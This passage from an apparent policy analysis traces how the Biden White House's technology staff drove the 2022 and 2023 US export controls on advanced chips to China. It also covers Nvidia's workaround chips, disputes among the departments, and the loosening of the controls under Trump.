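The argument against dividing technology policy among offices is that it makes it hard to know who is responsible. Biden kept the separation between the NSC, the NEC and OSTP that Schulman and Riikonen had criticized in their CNAS plan, and tried to connect the offices through shared staff. A company that made quantum computers might still have had to follow Neuberger on encryption, OSTP on research, Chhabra on China and the Treasury on investment.

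The White House also needed someone to settle disagreements between these offices. Matheny's post suited this role because he worked in both the NSC and OSTP. If the post was empty from mid-2022 to mid-2024, the White House had no technology coordinator when it issued the first chip controls and the investment order, and Sullivan or his principal deputy would have had to settle any dispute the staff could not resolve.

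There is little sign, however, that the division caused a major policy to fail. Chivvis and Hsia describe serious fights between the NSC and departments such as the Treasury, but none between Chhabra's staff and Neuberger's. The former officials they interviewed may, though, have been more willing to talk about quarrels with other departments than about quarrels with colleagues.

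## Moving a policy through the agencies: the chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, more than twenty months after Biden took office, BIS restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The technology directorate had pushed for the controls from the start, but they required support from several departments, a decision by the president and a regulation that only the Commerce Department could issue.

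Most of what is known about the internal debate comes from people who took part, including the former officials whom the Carnegie Endowment interviewed. In 2025, Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom declined to be named. Public documents confirm the dates and technical limits but contain little evidence of who persuaded whom.

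### Export controls and goods made abroad

A seller who needs an export licence applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review the application. If BIS has announced a "presumption of denial", the seller can expect a refusal and often does not apply.

Goods made outside the United States were harder to control. In 2019 the Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised. Suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports.

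The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on them. Because chip factories around the world use American machines, the rule let the Commerce Department stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from supplying Huawei.

Biden's staff wanted to use the rule against a whole country for certain chips. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS from April 2022, explained the effect in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). If a Chinese company designed a chip above the limits, TSMC could no longer make it and sell it back to the company.

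### From the transition to Biden's approval

During the transition, the incoming technology staff were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment, according to The Wire China. They later extended the plan to AI chips. Sullivan backed them, but it is unclear who gave the first instruction.

The directorate's first contribution was analysis. McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics team looked for points in the supply chain where the United States and its allies had a near monopoly, and for legal powers to use that position. They worked with OSTP and the Pentagon, and consulted leading AI companies informally. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the team assumed AI would improve steeply as developers used more computing power. On that assumption, a modest early restriction would have a large effect later, and delaying it would lose much of that effect.

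The staff then had to involve the departments. The interagency policy committee on technology competition was the natural place for this, although its papers are not public. Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. With the directorate's strategy paper already approved, the staff had a first plan for the controls by late 2021.

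The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. The NSC staff, the Pentagon, State and Energy wanted broad limits. Commerce, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury were more doubtful. Treasury officials expected China to catch up in any case, and thought the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. They argued that cutting off the supply would push China to build its own industry.

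The NSC staff answered that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American suppliers, so continued sales would help China's military without keeping the country dependent. Chipmakers also lobbied them heavily, warning of severe damage to the industry. Chivvis and Hsia call these warnings dubious because demand elsewhere was growing and the world had limited capacity to make advanced chips. Nvidia's later results support their view. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

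Biden sided with the NSC staff. He had signed off on the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but told his team to "use a scalpel" and keep them narrow. On technology competition with China in general, four people recalled a more aggressive instruction to "go for the jugular." The final policy was both narrow and aggressive, covering few products but allowing almost no sales of them.

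The Carnegie Endowment says debate among senior officials delayed the controls until October 2022. Biden could still have approved them early in the year if he settled the direction and the departments kept arguing about the details. By the end of 2021, work on using the foreign direct product rule was apparently far enough along that Sullivan asked colleagues at a Christmas party why they would not do the same to Russia. The administration applied the rule to Russia in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

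### Writing the rule

Estevez took over BIS after Biden had approved the policy. His agency had to turn it into a regulation that exporters could follow and the government could enforce.

BIS had to define the controlled chips by properties that an exporter could measure, rather than by their usefulness for AI. When a company asked how BIS had defined AI, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export rules, replied that the controls depended on a chip's technical specifications and used no definition of AI. Her answer appears in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), the text of an industry briefing.

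The White House stayed closely involved in these details. In CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (January 2025), Estevez recalled Sunday afternoon calls with Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the fine points of a single technical limit, and wondering, "Shouldn't Jake be doing something else?"

Estevez told the story to show how important export controls had become, but it also illustrates the complaint that the NSC staff micromanages departments. The case for central control was that BIS could not settle a dispute between its own department and the Pentagon. Officials also wanted secrecy so that China would not learn the scale of the plan and, presumably, stock up on chips and machines before the rule took effect.

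Central control also had drawbacks. Senior congressional staff complained to Chivvis and Hsia that the White House was too secretive about its China strategy and paid too little attention to their views. Secrecy probably also made it harder to check the technical limits with people who build chips. Estevez admitted that almost nobody on his team had made a semiconductor.

### Allies, and the decision to go first

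American controls on chipmaking machines would achieve less if China could buy similar machines from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. The White House had been negotiating with both governments for months, but they were reluctant. Only they could restrict these sales, unless the United States used the foreign direct product rule against its own allies.

The administration went ahead alone. Estevez called this a "down payment" that showed allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. He told the CNAS audience that the risk was limited for the time being, because the eleven or so types of machine on the new list had no foreign competitors. Emily Kilcrease, a CNAS researcher, pointed out there that applying American law abroad had caused friction with allies before. Estevez replied that countries with similar controls could have an exemption.

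In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow with controls of their own. Raimondo took a larger part in the talks once trade ministers were handling them for the allies. The American decision to act first seems to have sped up the agreement, but the allies' rules remained looser, and the governments continued to disagree about which machines to cover and whether their citizens could service equipment in China.

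### August to October 2022

Two events in the summer of 2022 added urgency. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. Former officials said the exercises made it easier to act but were not the reason for the policy.

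On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, without first publishing a rule. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the restrictions became public on September 1 and caused several weeks of confusion and criticism because nobody outside the government had seen the rest of the policy.

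Sullivan explained the reasoning in a September 16 speech published by the White House. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies. For advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips, which store data, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

The older approach of staying two generations ahead had a weakness in the case of AI, because a developer who cannot buy the newest chips can link together many older ones, though this costs more and uses more electricity. Chhabra later argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the approach had become popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival preparing to fight it.

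The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule three weeks after the speech, and Kendler cited Sullivan's new standard as the aim of the measures. BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. BIS said the need was too urgent for the usual notice period.

| Target | What the rule restricted | Start date |
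|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in China | American tools and parts for plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips above set levels | October 7 |
| Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment | Parts and other items for developing or producing such equipment in China | October 7 |
| Americans working with China's chip industry | Support for factories above the same limits | October 12 |
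| AI chips | Chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second | October 21 |
| Supercomputers | Chips and other items for Chinese machines capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) within a set physical volume | October 21 |

BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. It applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications, but promised to review those involving factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case. A temporary licence let some foreign companies keep using Chinese suppliers for work on products destined for other countries.

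The published justification emphasized nuclear weapons, missiles, military planning and surveillance. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the development of language models had also been a big focus, but that weapons design was easier for people to understand in 2022. He conceded that designing weapons does not take chips on the scale the controls affected. He argued more broadly that because China's military could use commercial AI, the United States had to accept some harm to civilian trade.

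### The A800 and the 2023 dispute

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions in the AI row of the table, so Nvidia needed to avoid only one of them. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. Its spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews (2022), that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

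BIS had chosen connection speed as a criterion because AI developers train large models on many chips that constantly exchange results. Slower connections leave chips idle until those results arrive. But engineers can partly work around that delay, and the A800 kept the A100's computing power.

Nvidia had a strong reason to stay in the market. When the restrictions arrived, it was expecting $400 million in sales to China in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2023). It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

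Estevez acknowledged to CSIS that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right." BIS began consulting chipmakers, AI companies and people who had built chips, including new colleagues in the Commerce Department's semiconductor subsidy office.

The departments spent months arguing about where to set the new limit. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other departments, presumably Defense, State and Energy, rejected the idea. This account comes from one anonymous source quoted in The Wire China, though four former officials described the wider debate.

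On October 17, 2023, BIS published the stricter version. It dropped connection speed as a criterion and used "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16, or 4,800. Slowing the connection does not change the score, so the A800 and H800 needed licences. BIS also considered a chip's performance relative to its area, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres.

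Commerce thus had the sole power to issue the rule, but it could not insist on its preferred limit once the White House and the other departments had rejected it. Commerce wanted a narrower rule, and Estevez argued that American companies might innovate less if they lost too much revenue, which would harm national security. But Raimondo supported extending controls to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, and she pressed allies hard to tighten their own.

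Nvidia responded in November 2023 with another set of chips for China. One of them, the H20, had less computing power than the H100, but its fast memory made it well suited to running trained AI models. The administration had expected to revise the limits about once a year, and the H20 shows why a single rule was not enough.

### Congress and weak enforcement

On October 6, 2023, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, wrote to Sullivan that BIS had failed to update and enforce the 2022 rule (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They cited recent advances by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and accused BIS of listening to the companies it regulated more than to Congress. They also objected that BIS had removed 27 organizations from a list of buyers it could not verify, after an average of 728 days on the list.

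BIS tightened the rule eleven days later. The letter is unlikely to have caused the change, which followed months of debate. Estevez defended contact with industry, saying that regulators had to talk to chipmakers to understand what they were regulating.

Estevez attributed the enforcement problems largely to a lack of money. The chairmen wrote that Congress had given BIS significant resources, but he told CSIS that his budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from funds for a separate programme on foreign technology in American networks and vehicles, while licence applications had at least doubled. Staff still had to search some licensing records by hand. Although the directorate could press for wider controls, it had no power to hire the agents and licensing officers needed to enforce them.

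The chairmen also asked Sullivan whether any department had formally recommended against the policy in the Principals or Deputies Committee. Later accounts describe strong disagreement over the policy's scope but do not establish whether anyone formally objected.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Raimondo said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." Estevez replied that she had meant controls were no substitute for investment at home. He described the controls as hurdles and did not expect them to stop China from developing advanced AI.

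Some evidence from 2024 suggests that the hurdles were real. In an interview with Estevez, Allen cited a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive that export controls were the company's biggest problem, ahead of money or staff. Allen had also heard from someone in contact with Huawei's suppliers that only about 20 percent of the AI chips SMIC made for Huawei were usable. The 20 percent figure is hearsay, and both claims may be out of date because the industry changes quickly.

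DeepSeek's success is evidence for both sides of the debate over whether the controls worked. The company built a competitive model despite the controls, but it used chips that the first version of the rules had failed to cover. Chhabra argued that China's progress should be compared with how far it would have got with unlimited access to American chips. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Chhabra was by then working for Anthropic, which campaigns for strong export controls.

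It is even harder to measure how far the controls encouraged China to make its own chips. Beijing had set out plans for self-sufficiency years before 2022, which supports the NSC staff's position. But the Treasury was concerned that a ban would speed up those plans and guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and that could be true even though the plans predate the controls.

### After January 2025

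Trump kept the directorate at first and appointed David Feith as its senior director. In April 2025 he fired Feith after meeting Laura Loomer, a far-right activist. The administration later closed the directorate and replaced it with a supply chain security team, The Wire China reported. There is no public sign that the White House had reopened it by late 2026.

In July 2025 the State Department closed its office for critical and emerging technology, which had helped coordinate policy on chips and AI. A department spokesperson said the reorganization had made decisions faster without harming core work. By September, BIS had lost at least 30 percent of its export control policy and licensing staff.

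The Trump administration initially tightened the chip controls by requiring a licence for the H20. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026.

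Some officials told The Wire China that the loss of expertise had led to these decisions and left China technology policy to the president's whim. Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, thinks the administration weakened the agencies deliberately, because formal security rules would have limited what it could offer in negotiations. Her explanation fits the sequence of events but depends on a motive the administration has not acknowledged.

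The more direct cause was Trump's choice. He first asked for 20 percent of the H20 revenue and settled for 15 after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had also argued publicly that Biden's last chip rule, which limited sales around the world, went too far. The loss of staff did not always lead to looser rules. In May 2025 the administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China without involving BIS's staff, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal over rare earth minerals.

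A working directorate could have warned Trump about what China might do with the chips and made sure he heard objections from the Pentagon before he agreed to a price. He could still have approved the sales, just as Biden had imposed the controls over the Treasury's objections.
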